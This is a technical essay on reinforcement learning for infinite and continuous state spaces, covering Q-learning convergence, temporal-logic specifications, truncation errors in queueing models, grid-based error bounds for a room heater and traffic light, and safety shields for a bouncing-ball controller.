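# Reinforcement learning for infinite-state and continuous-state environments: continuous control, queues, branching processes and recursion

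## Finite decision models and where their guarantees stop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent tries an action, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward. Over many trials it comes to favour the actions that yield the most reward. The mathematical guarantees are strongest when the environment has finitely many states, such as the squares of a board or the settings of a machine. Many environments have infinitely many states. A temperature can take any value in an interval, a queue or a population can grow without limit, and a computer procedure can keep calling itself before its earlier calls have finished. Engineers also want proof in these environments that learning arrives at the right behaviour and, where a mistake could hurt somebody, that the resulting system is safe.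 How much can be proved depends on what makes the number of states infinite and on which parts of the finite theory require a finite number of states.

### States, actions and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A run is the resulting infinite sequence of states and actions.

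A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its choices can depend on the whole history and can be random, but in a finite MDP with discounted rewards (defined below), some policy that uses only the current state does as well as any other. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain and the system is a Markov chain, which moves between states at random.

There are two common ways to add up the rewards along a run. Total reward is the plain sum, which can be infinite or oscillate without settling. Discounted reward multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If no single reward is larger than R, the discounted sum cannot exceed R/(1 − γ), so with rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, no run is worth more than 100. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) note in *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* that discounting by γ works like ending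 the process at each step with probability 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99.

Write Q(s, a) for the best expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, b)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions b available there. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards. Q appears on both sides of the equation, and the right-hand side can be read as a rule that turns any table of guesses for Q into a new table. Applying the rule to two tables multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ, so exactly one table stays unchanged. This table, called the fixed point, holds the optimal values. An agent that knows it acts optimally by picking the action with the largest entry for its current state.

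### Q-learning and its convergence theorem

Computing that table directly requires the transition probabilities, and a learner usually does not have them. Q-learning does without. The learner keeps a table of guesses, and each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′, it changes one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, b)]

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the latest estimate. Suppose the old entry is 5, the reward is 1, the best entry at the next state is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the entry moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 10, which makes it 5.5. The update uses no transition probabilities, which is why the method is called model-free.

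Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that for a finite MDP with bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, every entry in the Q-table converges to its optimal value with probability 1 under two conditions. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each state-action pair must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum.

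Learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy the condition. A constant rate of 0.1 does not, because the squares add up without limit, and the entry keeps fluctuating with each piece of random evidence. Rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on also fail, because they shrink so fast that the initial guess keeps at least half its weight however much evidence arrives.

In the proof, Watkins and Dayan imagine writing each learning step on a card and stacking the cards in order. They use this deck to define an artificial game. The player searches down from the top for a card that matches the current state and action, then tosses a coin weighted by that card's learning rate. Depending on the result, the player either replays the recorded step or discards the card and keeps searching. After n steps, the Q-learning table holds exactly the optimal values of the game with n cards. As the deck grows, the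 game's probabilities approach those of the real process, so its optimal values approach the real ones.

That last step relies on finiteness because it needs one depth of deck at which the game is close to the real process for every state simultaneously. With finitely many states, one can take the largest of the depths that the individual states need, but with infinitely many there may be no largest. In *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, Regehr and Ayoub (2021) prove that the Bellman equation has a unique solution, which gives the optimal values, even when the state space is countably infinite, but they state the convergence of Q-learning only for finite MDPs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent text, still gives the theorem for a finite discounted MDP with essentially the same conditions.

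The theorem also assumes a look-up table with a separate entry for each state and action, which is impossible to store if there are infinitely many states or actions. Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations.

### Specifications, automata and the product

Rewards are numbers attached to single steps, and what people want is often awkward to express that way. A specification states precisely which runs count as correct. A safety specification requires every state of the run to lie in a safe set, and a reachability specification requires some state to lie in a target set. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for building richer specifications from "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use LTL to restate some classic control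 exercises: a pole on a cart should always stay up, a car in a valley should eventually reach its goal, and a pendulum should eventually be upright and remain so.

Some specifications need memory. Suppose a robot starts in the dock of a two-room building, where the other room is a store. At each step it can stay or try to move to the other room, and a move succeeds with probability 0.9. It must visit the store at least once and eventually remain in the dock for good. No rule based only on the current room can achieve this, because the robot never reaches the store if the rule in the dock is to stay, and never remains in the dock for good if the rule there is to move, even occasionally.

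The missing information is whether the robot has been to the store yet. A finite automaton, a machine with finitely many memory states that changes state as it reads what happens along the run, can record this. Two states suffice here. The automaton starts in "empty" and switches permanently to "loaded" when the robot enters the store. Treating each pair of robot state and automaton state as one state gives a new MDP, the product, with three reachable states: (dock, empty), (store, loaded) and (dock, loaded). The policy that moves in the first two and stays in (dock, loaded) meets the specification with probability 1.

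*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) states that each policy on the product corresponds to a policy on the original MDP with the same value. The policy on the original MDP uses the automaton as its memory. A learner does not have to build the product in advance. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) point out in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that it can sample the system, update the automaton alongside and combine the two results, without knowing the transition probabilities. An automaton that has choices of its own needs an extra property for this to work, but a deterministic one like the robot's always has it.

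The last step is to attach rewards to the product and run Q-learning on it. For the robot, a reward of 1 for each step in (dock, loaded) is enough. In general, though, a plausible reward can favour the wrong policy. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) compare two policies for a specification that requires some good event to recur forever. One always brings the event about every ten steps. The other brings it about at every step on half of its runs and never on the rest. If each event earns 1, the first policy averages 0.1 per step and the second averages 0.5, so a learner that maximises average reward picks the second, which violates the specification on half of its runs.

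### Three different guarantees

An algorithm's convergence does not imply that the system is safe.

The Q-learning theorem guarantees convergence in the limit, meaning that the value of the learned policy approaches the best possible value as learning continues forever. It does not specify how long this takes, so it gives no guarantee about the policy in the table when training stops and the controller is installed.

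The user of a PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning algorithm chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. After N observed transitions, the algorithm's policy is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, and N can be bounded in advance. A problem is PAC-learnable if such an algorithm exists, as it does for discounted rewards in finite MDPs. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no such algorithm exists for safety and reachability specifications if the bound on N may depend only on ε, δ and the sizes of the MDP and the specification.

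An MDP with two states shows why. The goal is to remain in the starting state forever. One action stays there with certainty, while the other leaves with a tiny probability p and never comes back. Until the learner has seen a departure, it has no evidence to tell the two actions apart. If p is one in a million, a thousand trials of the bad action reveal the difference with a probability of about 0.001, and for any number of trials there is a p small enough that they will probably not reveal it. Yet if chosen forever, the good action satisfies the specification with probability 1 and the bad one with probability 0. Discounting hides this difference. With a reward of 1 per step in the starting state and γ = 0.99, the good action has a value of 100 and the bad one about 99.99, so a learner that confuses them loses very little.

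Yang and colleagues sharpened this by showing that an LTL specification is PAC-learnable exactly when a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "Safe for the next fifty steps" therefore is learnable, unlike "always safe".

Extra knowledge can restore the guarantee. Perez and colleagues give their algorithm one more number, roughly the time a run needs to settle into a set of states it will never leave and to visit each of them twice. A polynomial number of samples is then enough. If the user knows only the smallest positive transition probability, their formula still gives a bound on the settling time, but the number of states appears in the exponent. For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about a trillion steps. The formula gives no bound for an infinite model, where a run can drift away forever and never settle.

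Safety with a stated probability is a claim about one policy on one system, for example that the run avoids all unsafe states with probability at least 0.99. A policy can meet this requirement and still be useless, like a heater that never overheats the room because it stays off. Conversely, a policy can be within 0.01 of optimal and still be dangerous if the best achievable probability of staying safe is only 0.6. The convergence theorem also requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, including actions that wreck the machine. This is a safety concern unless the learner trains in a simulator, where those actions only use computing time.

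### What goes wrong when one cuts the model short

The obvious way to apply the finite theory to an infinite environment is to truncate the environment, keeping only the first N states and dropping the rest. This sometimes works very well, but it can also produce a wrong answer that looks reliable.

Consider a backlog of jobs. At each step it rises by one with probability 0.6 and falls by one with probability 0.4. It starts at 1. What is the probability h that it is ever empty? To empty from 2, it must first get down to 1 and then from 1 to 0, and each of these has probability h. So

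h = 0.4 + 0.6 · h²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3, because there is no discounting to guarantee a unique fixed point. The smaller solution is the right one, since the probability of emptying within n steps starts at 0 and increases with n but never exceeds 2/3. *Introducing Divergence for Infinite Probabilistic Models* (Finkel, Haddad and Ye, 2023) gives the general formula, by which the probability of emptying from a backlog of m is 2/3 to the power m. Starting from a single job, the backlog grows without end in one run out of three.

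If the backlog is capped, and any increase at the cap fails to happen, then the backlog empties with probability 1. A programmer can introduce such a cap almost by accident, by using an array of fixed length or a variable with a maximum. From any length, an unbroken series of departures would empty the backlog. The chance of such a series is positive, and because the backlog can't grow past the cap, there are endless opportunities for one to occur. Runs that would have grown for ever without the cap now reach it and eventually empty. A larger cap makes the wait longer but leaves the probability of emptying at 1.

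Suppose instead that the run stops at the cap and counts as a failure to empty. The figures then look quite different:

| Cap | Growth blocked: probability of emptying | Growth blocked: average steps to empty | Cap counts as failure: probability of emptying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 33 | 0.616 |
| 10 | 1 | 283 | 0.661 |
| 20 | 1 | about 16,600 | 0.6666 |
| No cap | 2/3 | – | 2/3 |

The last column gives a lower bound on the true value, because every run that empties before reaching the cap is also a run of the infinite model. In this example, the bound approaches it quickly.

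The false certainty can also change decisions. If the operator could instead hire a contractor at the start who clears the backlog with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails for good, hiring would be better in the infinite model, where waiting succeeds with probability 2/3, but worse in the blocked model, where waiting succeeds with probability 1. Q-learning would not reveal the mistake. Watkins and Dayan extend their theorem to undiscounted problems in which every run is bound to end. The blocked model is one of these, because from any length up to 10, a streak of departures ends the run within ten steps with probability at least 0.4 to the tenth power, about one in ten thousand. The extension uses the smallest such probability over all states, which is positive because there are finitely many states. All the conditions therefore hold, and the learner converges to the wrong decision with probability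 1.

Whether a bound is useful for safety also depends on which event is bad. If the goal is to empty a backlog, the lower bound of 0.661 on the probability of reaching zero is a guarantee. If the state is instead a fuel reserve and reaching zero is the disaster, safety requires an upper bound. About 0.339 of the probability ends up at the cap of 10, and the truncated model alone cannot rule out that all of those runs later fall to zero. Its upper bound is therefore 0.661 + 0.339 = 1, which is uninformative.

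Exploring further does not always close such a gap. Faure, Finkel and Ye (2026), in *Quantitative Reachability Properties Beyond Decisiveness*, study decisive Markov chains, in which a run reaches, with probability 1, either the target or a state from which the target is unreachable. In a decisive chain, the share of runs that have done neither shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows, and for several families of chains Faure and colleagues compute in advance how many steps are enough for a given precision. The backlog with a 0.6 chance of growth is not decisive. Zero remains reachable from every length, so a run that has not reached zero stays undecided, and the share of such runs never falls below 1/3.

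The calculation still works because the queue is unlikely to empty from the states that the truncation dropped. From a backlog of 10, the probability of ever emptying is 2/3 to the tenth power, or about 0.017. Finkel and colleagues use this kind of fact in an algorithm. The user specifies a precision and supplies a function that bounds the chance of reaching the target from each state. The algorithm explores until the function drops below half of that precision, makes the states at the edge absorbing, so that a run entering them stays there, and solves the resulting finite model. With a requested precision of 0.04, it cuts the backlog at 10 and returns an interval from 0.661 to 0.668, which contains 2/3. *STAMINA* (2019) describes software that uses a related method. It stops exploring when the estimated probability of getting to a state falls below a threshold, and it routes everything beyond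 into one absorbing state so that the lost probability can be tracked.

The function in Finkel and colleagues' method has to come from reasoning about the infinite chain, because it cannot be computed from the first ten states alone. An abstraction is a simpler model whose answers carry over to the original, exactly or within a stated error. Proving that they carry over also requires reasoning about the original. Without that proof, a finite model is a guess about the infinite one, even if every calculation in it is correct.

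The proof takes a different form for each source of infinity. Continuous measurements, such as temperature, need a bound on the error that a grid introduces, and counters, such as the length of a queue, need a condition that stops them growing forever. For populations, the state is a list of individuals that can be any length. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Branching Markov Decision Processes*, observe that the usual Q-learning proof fails there because neither the contraction at each step nor the bound on the values is available, so the proof has to rely on the population dying out. When procedures call one another, the call stack, which lists the unfinished calls, can reach any depth even though the program has finitely many lines.

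## A room heater controlled through a grid of temperatures

A thermostat that holds a room between 19 and 21 degrees and rounds its readings to a grid of 0.01-degree steps has only about two hundred temperatures to handle, few enough for an ordinary Q-table. *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues, 2020) combines an error bound for such grids with the convergence theorem for Q-learning, and tests the method on a heater, a traffic light and a model of a car. The heater is the best example for judging the guarantee because readers can check its numbers with a pocket calculator.

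### The room and its grid

The general model is x(k+1) = f(x(k), ν(k), ς(k)). Here x(k) is the state at step k, ν(k) is the input that the controller picks from a finite list, and ς(k) is random noise, drawn afresh at every step. For the heater, with an outside temperature of −1 degree and a heating element at 50 degrees, this becomes

x(k+1) = (0.978 − 0.05ν) · x(k) + 2.5ν − 0.022 + 0.3162 · ς(k)

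The input ν takes one of ten values between 0.03 and 0.57. At 20 degrees, an input of 0.3 roughly balances the heat loss, and noise typically moves the temperature by about 0.3 degrees in either direction. The controller must keep the temperature between 19 and 21 degrees for ten steps.

Lavaei and colleagues cut the range into cells of width δ and pick one representative point in each. The grid model is a finite MDP with these points as its states. Each step applies f to the current point and rounds the result to the representative point of its cell.

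Somebody who knows f can compute all the transition probabilities of this model and solve it directly. The learner does not know f, so it runs ordinary Q-learning and observes only which cell the temperature is in. It never builds the model, which also saves memory. With 5,000 cells and ten inputs, a table of transition probabilities has 250 million entries, while a Q-table has 50,000 for each time step. After training, the controller reads the temperature, finds the cell and looks up the action.

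### Tasks that a finite run can settle

The method covers specifications in co-safe LTL. In this part of LTL, "not" can appear only directly before a basic statement such as "the temperature is above 19", and statements combine with "and", "or", "next" and "until". A run that satisfies such a specification does so within finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo it. A finite automaton can therefore track the run, enter an accepting state as soon as the specification is satisfied, and stay there.

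"Reach the charging point without touching the wall" is co-safe. "Always stay between 19 and 21 degrees" is not, because no finite stretch of good behaviour settles it. Lavaei and colleagues fix a horizon of T steps, and this brings the heater back in, since "safe now, and at the next step, and at the one after that" uses only "and" and "next". The automaton counts safe steps up to ten and drops into a dead state if the temperature leaves the range. Every run ends by step T, so Q-learning needs no discounting here. (Goals with no time limit need other methods, because the error bound below grows with T.)

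The learner earns a reward of 1 when the automaton first enters its accepting state and 0 at every other step, so the expected total reward equals the probability of success. However, the learner gets no signal until it first succeeds by chance, which may take a long time if the task has several stages.

Lavaei and colleagues therefore add a shaped reward. They give each automaton state a number, its potential, and on each transition the learner earns the potential of the new state minus that of the old one. The potential depends on d, the smallest number of transitions from that state to the accepting state:

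P(d) = κ · (d₀ − d) / (d_max − 1) for d > 0, and P(0) = 1

Here d₀ is the distance from the initial state and κ is a small positive number. States from which success is impossible have distance d_max, which is one more than the longest finite distance.

For example, a robot might have to visit three stations in order without falling into a pit. The initial distance is 3 and the pit has distance 4. With κ = 0.03, the potential is 0 at the start, 0.01 after the first station, 0.02 after the second, 1 after the third and −0.01 in the pit. Reaching each of the first two stations gives a reward of 0.01, and reaching the third gives 0.98. Falling into the pit after the second station gives a reward of −0.03.

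Along any run, the differences in potential add up to the final potential, because the initial potential is 0. A successful run therefore earns exactly 1, and a failed run earns between −0.01 and 0.02. The spread among failures, κ = 0.03, limits how far the extra rewards can distort the ranking of policies. Lavaei and colleagues prove that the extra rewards don't change which policy is best if κ is smaller than the difference in success probability between the best policy and the next best. That difference is unknown when the dynamics are unknown, but the inequality in their proof also shows that a policy with the highest shaped reward has a success probability at most κ, here three percentage points, below the best.

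The paper does not claim that this shaping always helps. The potentials depend only on the automaton, not on how the system moves, so in some MDPs the plain reward may work as well or better.

### The error bound

For any policy that acts on cells, the probability of success in the grid model and the probability of success in the real system differ by at most

ε = T · δ · H · L

The cell width δ appears because a temperature can be up to δ away from the point that represents it. H is a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the probabilities of the next state change as the present state changes. The factor T appears because each step adds its own error of this kind. L is the size of the set that the specification concerns, which is a length for one variable, an area for two and a volume for three.

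A policy learned on the grid, even if it is the best one there, can fall short of the best policy for the room by up to twice this error, or 2ε. If it succeeds on the grid with probability p, it succeeds in the room with probability at least p − ε, while the best policy for the room might reach p + ε. The theorem also allows a gap of 2ε between the best success probabilities on the two models, but the paper's table of results uses ε. The smaller bound is correct because, at each step, the value of the best action differs between the models by no more than the largest difference in any single action's value.

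For a linear system with one variable and normally distributed noise, H is 2|a| / (σ√(2π)), where a is the coefficient of the present state and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The heater has a of at most 0.978 and σ = 0.3162, so

H = 2 × 0.978 / (0.3162 × 2.5066) ≈ 2.468

With T = 10 and δ = 0.01, the error T · δ · H is 0.2468, which matches the value Lavaei and colleagues report. In the traffic example, a = 0.39 and σ = 1.9494, so H ≈ 0.160 and the error is 0.0160, which also matches their value.

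Both figures leave out L, or take it to be 1. But the heater's safe range is 2 degrees wide, and the traffic density can be anywhere from 0 to 20 vehicles. Applied as written, the formula gives 0.49 for the heater and 0.32 for the traffic light.

The printed figures are still valid, because this H already accounts for the width of the safe range. The next temperature follows a bell curve. If the present temperature changes by a small amount, the curve shifts by 0.978 times that amount, falling on one side and rising on the other. The total area of the change is twice the height of the peak times the distance of the shift. The peak has height 1/(σ√(2π)), so this area, per degree, is exactly H. Since H covers all possible next temperatures, multiplying it by the width of the safe range would count that width twice.

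The factor L comes from an older form of the bound. *FAUST²* (Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate, 2014), a paper on software that builds such grids from a known model, uses a constant that limits how much the curve's height changes at any single point. Turning a height into a probability then requires multiplying by the size of the state space. For normal noise, the curve's steepest slope is 1/(σ²√(2πe)), the constant that *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) uses in an example. This method gives an error of about 0.47 for the heater and 0.050 for the traffic light at δ = 0.01, so the printed bounds are tighter as well as valid.

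The bounds could be tighter still. Half of the changed area is a gain and half is a loss, so the probability of any one event changes by at most half of H per degree. This would reduce the heater's error bound from 0.247 to about 0.123.

For a useful guarantee, such as ε = 0.01, the printed formula requires δ = 0.01 / (10 × 2.468), or about 0.0004 degrees, which splits the 2-degree range into roughly 4,900 cells. The halved bound needs about 2,500. A less noisy room needs a finer grid, because the bound relies on noise to blur the difference between neighbouring starting points. H is inversely proportional to σ, so a room with a tenth of the noise needs ten times as many cells.

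The guarantee also depends on knowing H, even though the system's dynamics are assumed to be unknown. In the linear case, an upper limit on the coefficients and a lower limit on the noise are enough, and an engineer may well know both. Lavaei and colleagues also suggest estimating the bell curve from recorded runs and taking the steepest change in the estimate. This method is weaker because the theorem needs an upper bound on H, and an estimate from data can be too low.

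### Results for the heater and the traffic light

The traffic example concerns a 500-metre stretch of road with two entries and one exit. A light controls one entry, and a step lasts 6.48 seconds. The number of vehicles follows

x(k+1) = 0.39 · x(k) + 6ν + 3 + 1.9494 · ς(k)

with ν = 1 for green and 0 for red. It has to stay below 20 for ten steps. In the table, "learned" is the Q-value of the initial state after a million training episodes, and "optimal" is the best probability on the same grid, which Lavaei and colleagues computed from the known dynamics.

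| δ | Heater: learned | Heater: optimal | Heater: ε | Traffic: learned | Traffic: optimal | Traffic: ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9698 | 0.9753 | 0.2468 | 0.9856 | 0.9995 | 0.0160 |
| 0.02 | 0.9745 | 0.9753 | 0.4936 | 0.9975 | 0.9995 | 0.0319 |
| 0.05 | 0.9543 | 0.9753 | 1.2339 | 0.9993 | 0.9995 | 0.0798 |
| 0.1 | 0.9779 | 0.9754 | 2.4678 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.1596 |
| 0.2 | 0.9732 | 0.9743 | 4.9357 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.3193 |

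For the heater, the bound exceeds 1 when δ is 0.05 or more. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound gives no information in those three rows, as the paper acknowledges. Even on the finest grid, it shows only that the best achievable probability for the real room is between 0.7285 and 1. The lower limit for the traffic light is much higher, at 0.9835, because its noise is large and each step carries over only 39 per cent of the previous density.

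The actual error is probably far smaller than the bound, because the heater's optimal probability changes by only 0.001 between the coarsest and the finest grid. This small change doesn't prove that the result is accurate for the room itself, but a true error near 0.25 would be surprising.

Three of the learned values are higher than the optimum on the same grid: the heater's at δ = 0.1 and the traffic light's at δ = 0.1 and 0.2. No policy on the grid can beat that optimum, so these values are overestimates. A separate test with the policy held fixed would give better evidence of how often it succeeds.

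A finer grid improves the guarantee but slows learning. The traffic table has about 40,000 entries at δ = 0.01 and about 4,000 at δ = 0.1, so with the same million episodes, each entry in the larger table gets about a tenth as much data. This explains why the learned value is lowest on the finest traffic grid. Lavaei and colleagues also compare the heater's policies after 100,000 and after 8 million episodes, and report that the policies approach the optimal one.

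In the traffic task, if the light stayed red, the density would settle near 5 and practically never reach 20. Under the specification as written, the best probability should therefore round to 1.0000. The optimum is instead 0.9995, which suggests that the computation also counts a density below zero as a failure.

### Seven variables

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. The heater's grid needs 4,900 cells for an error of 0.01, and a grid with that many intervals for each of seven variables would have about 7 × 10²⁵ cells. Learning avoids the table of transition probabilities but still needs at least one Q-value for each cell and input.

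For their third experiment, Lavaei and colleagues stopped using a grid. They used a model of a BMW 320i with seven variables: two for position and one each for steering angle, speed, yaw angle (the direction in which the car points), yaw rate and slip angle. Over the ranges in the paper, a spacing of 0.01 in every variable would produce about 5 × 10¹⁶ cells. The car is travelling on a two-lane road when an accident blocks its lane, and it has to steer around the obstacle.

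The learning algorithm was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one neural network to choose the input and another to estimate its value. DDPG learned the manoeuvre in under 5,000 episodes with the shaped reward, but had no success in 10,000 episodes with the plain reward. The paper shows 100 simulated drives from varying positions, with initial speeds between 16 and 18 metres per second.

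This is good evidence for the shaping but weak evidence of safety. DDPG has no convergence guarantee, and without a grid there is no ε either. Even if all 100 drives went well, they would only show with 95 per cent confidence that the car fails less than about 3 per cent of the time. Proving more about a trained network requires a separate certificate. The printed equations also add half a unit of noise to every variable at every millisecond. If that noise were standard normal, a single step would carry the slip angle out of its permitted range about five times in six, so the simulated noise was presumably much smaller.

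### The position inside the cell

The Q-learning theorem applies to MDPs, but the cells that a real room passes through need not form one. Each step in the room starts from the actual temperature rather than from the representative point that the grid model uses.

On the heater's coarsest grid, the top cell runs from 20.8 to 21.0 degrees. If the controller chooses the lowest heat, the chance of exceeding 21 degrees at the next step is about 2 per cent from 20.8 degrees and about 8 per cent from 21.0. Earlier cells give some information about where in the cell the temperature lies, since a room that has just warmed up from well below is more likely to be near the bottom. The probabilities of the next cell therefore depend on earlier cells as well as the present one, which an MDP does not allow.

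Lavaei and colleagues treat the observed cells as if they came from the finite grid model and then apply the convergence theorem to that model. This is correct if the true state is reset to its cell's representative point after every step. A simulator can do this by overwriting a variable, but it is not possible in a real room. Training takes place in a simulator anyway, since a million ten-step episodes at one step a minute would last 19 years. However, an ordinary simulator that only reports cells does not reset the state.

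*Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) makes the reset explicit by estimating the transition probabilities from simulations that start at the centre of each cell. The method then requires trajectories from the centre to stay far enough from the edge of the permitted region that trajectories from anywhere else in the cell also stay inside it.

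*Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (Kara, Saldi and Yüksel, 2021) gives a more general answer that doesn't need resets. It treats the grid as a crude sensor: the true state still follows an MDP, but the learner sees only which cell the state is in. The paper proves that Q-learning on these readings converges with probability 1 under three conditions. The learning rate for each entry must shrink in inverse proportion to the number of visits, the learner must try every action in every cell infinitely often, and the exploration policy must drive the true state towards a single long-run distribution.

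The limit is the optimal Q-table of a finite MDP whose transition probabilities are averages over each cell, weighted by how often the exploration policy visits each part of the cell. This MDP is different from the one with representative points. In the heater's top cell, the learner arrives at a risk near 2 per cent if exploration mostly stays near 20.8 degrees, and near 8 per cent if it lingers near 21.0. Two learners with the same grid and unlimited data can therefore learn different tables if they explore differently.

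Both tables are nearly optimal if the cells are small. Kara and colleagues bound the loss of the learned policy by a constant times (1/M)^(1/d), where M is the number of cells and d is the number of variables. Their result assumes a bounded state space and continuity conditions similar to those behind H. Halving the bound requires twice as many cells for one variable and 128 times as many for seven.

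Their theorems do not cover the heater exactly, because they concern discounted costs over an infinite run and the heater's task ends after ten steps. Their explicit bounds also require a cost that changes gradually with the state, but the heater's reward jumps at 19 and 21 degrees.

For a fixed horizon, the same idea works backwards from the last step. Suppose the learner keeps a separate table for each step and explores by a fixed rule that depends only on the step and the cell. The entries for the last step average the outcomes from different points in each cell, so they converge. The entries for the step before average quantities that have already converged, and so on back to the first step. Each average covers points at most δ apart, so if no cell straddles the edge of the safe range, each step adds an error of at most δ · H and the total error is at most T · δ · H. The heater's guarantee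 therefore still holds without resets under this kind of exploration. If the learner changes how it explores as it improves, the weights in these averages keep changing, and this argument does not show that its table converges.

*Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to unbounded state spaces and studies where to place the cells. It also shows that Q-learning on cells has the same limit as estimating a finite model from the observed transitions and solving it. The weights inside a cell depend on the exploration policy, the system and the grid, so the designer cannot choose them freely.

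### Grids from data, and fewer cells

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 estimates the grid's transition probabilities from a finite sample and tracks the uncertainty so that it can still give guarantees. The result is usually an interval MDP, which gives each transition a lower and an upper limit on its probability instead of a single number. The designer then computes the policy with the best worst case over all probabilities inside the intervals. If the intervals hold with 99 per cent confidence, the resulting lower limit on the probability of success does too.

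*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) presents an algorithm that produces controllers with guarantees even when only a black-box simulator is available. *DARSY* (2026) implements the approach as a software tool with PAC guarantees, and reports that no general-purpose tool for it existed before. For the heater, such a method would replace a Q-value of uncertain accuracy with a lower bound at a stated confidence level.

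According to *DARSY*, some earlier methods assume that only the distribution of the noise is unknown, while others allow completely unknown dynamics but still require a known Lipschitz constant. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a drawback of relying on this constant. The constant is used to compute a set containing every state that the system might reach from a cell, and this set can be so large that it allows transitions that never appear in the data. The probability intervals for these transitions have a lower bound of zero, and the worst-case calculation has to allow for them.

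Some of this caution arises because each target cell has its own probability interval, so the worst case can combine extremes that could not occur together. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) add limits on the probability of landing in whole clusters of cells. In a second variant, the system moves to a cluster with a fixed probability, and the worst case determines only which cell it reaches within that cluster. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that both variants give tighter guarantees than interval MDPs without adding cells to the grid, and that the second variant's are tighter still. The second is also faster to solve because it needs no linear programming.

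*FAUST²* included an adaptive option, which starts with a coarse grid and splits only the cells with a large local error until the total error falls below the user's limit. This helps when the system is much more sensitive in some regions than in others. *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (2026) uses no cells. It estimates the value at a point as a weighted average over observed states, with weights from a similarity function called a kernel. The method learns from a single run without resets and has a convergence proof for discounted rewards. The user has to choose the kernel, and the paper describes that choice as non-trivial.

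The number of grid cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Compositional methods address this directly by splitting a large system into parts, building a small grid for each and bounding how much the parts influence one another. Seven separate grids of 4,900 cells have 34,300 cells in total, compared with 7 × 10²⁵ for the joint grid. Lavaei and colleagues list several such constructions for networks with known dynamics, and *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) applies the idea to abstractions built from data. The saving is largest when the parts interact weakly, as rooms in a building do through their walls. A car is much harder to split because its steering angle, yaw rate and slip angle depend on one another at every instant.

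## Blocking unsafe actions on a bouncing ball

The heater's guarantee covers only the trained policy, not the temperatures the room passes through while the learner experiments. A shield is meant to keep the system safe during training as well. It works out in advance which actions keep the system safe in each state and removes the others before the learner chooses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which brought the idea to reinforcement learning, points out that a shield does not depend on the internals of the learning algorithm, so the same shield can be used with a Q-table or a neural network.

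With a shield, Q-learning can also converge without trying dangerous actions. A shield that removes actions from a finite MDP leaves a smaller finite MDP, in which Q-learning converges to the best policy the shield allows.

### A ball that is lost long before it stops

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses a bouncing ball as its main example. The state consists of the ball's height and velocity. The ball starts at a height between 7 and 10 metres, and at each bounce it keeps a random 85 to 97 per cent of its speed. Every 0.1 seconds a player either hits the ball downwards or does nothing.

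A hit works only when the ball is at least 4 metres above the ground. If the ball is falling at less than 4 metres per second, the hit speeds it up to 4. If it is rising at speed v, the hit sends it down at a speed between 0.9v + 4 and v + 4. Each hit costs 1, and the player wants to use as few as possible in 120 seconds. The safety specification is that the ball is never dead, meaning within a centimetre of the ground and moving no faster than 1 metre per second.

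The shield has to intervene while the ball is still high, because blocking only the last action before the ball dies would be useless. Once a bounce no longer carries the ball up to 4 metres, the player cannot reach it again. The ball may still bounce about twenty times over the next 18 seconds, but it cannot be saved.

### Deleting cells until nothing changes

Brorholt and colleagues divide the ball's possible heights and velocities into square cells. For each cell and action, they list the cells the ball could occupy 0.1 seconds later. They then treat the problem as a game in which the player picks an action and an opponent picks any cell on the list. Probabilities no longer matter, so a landing with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as a likely one.

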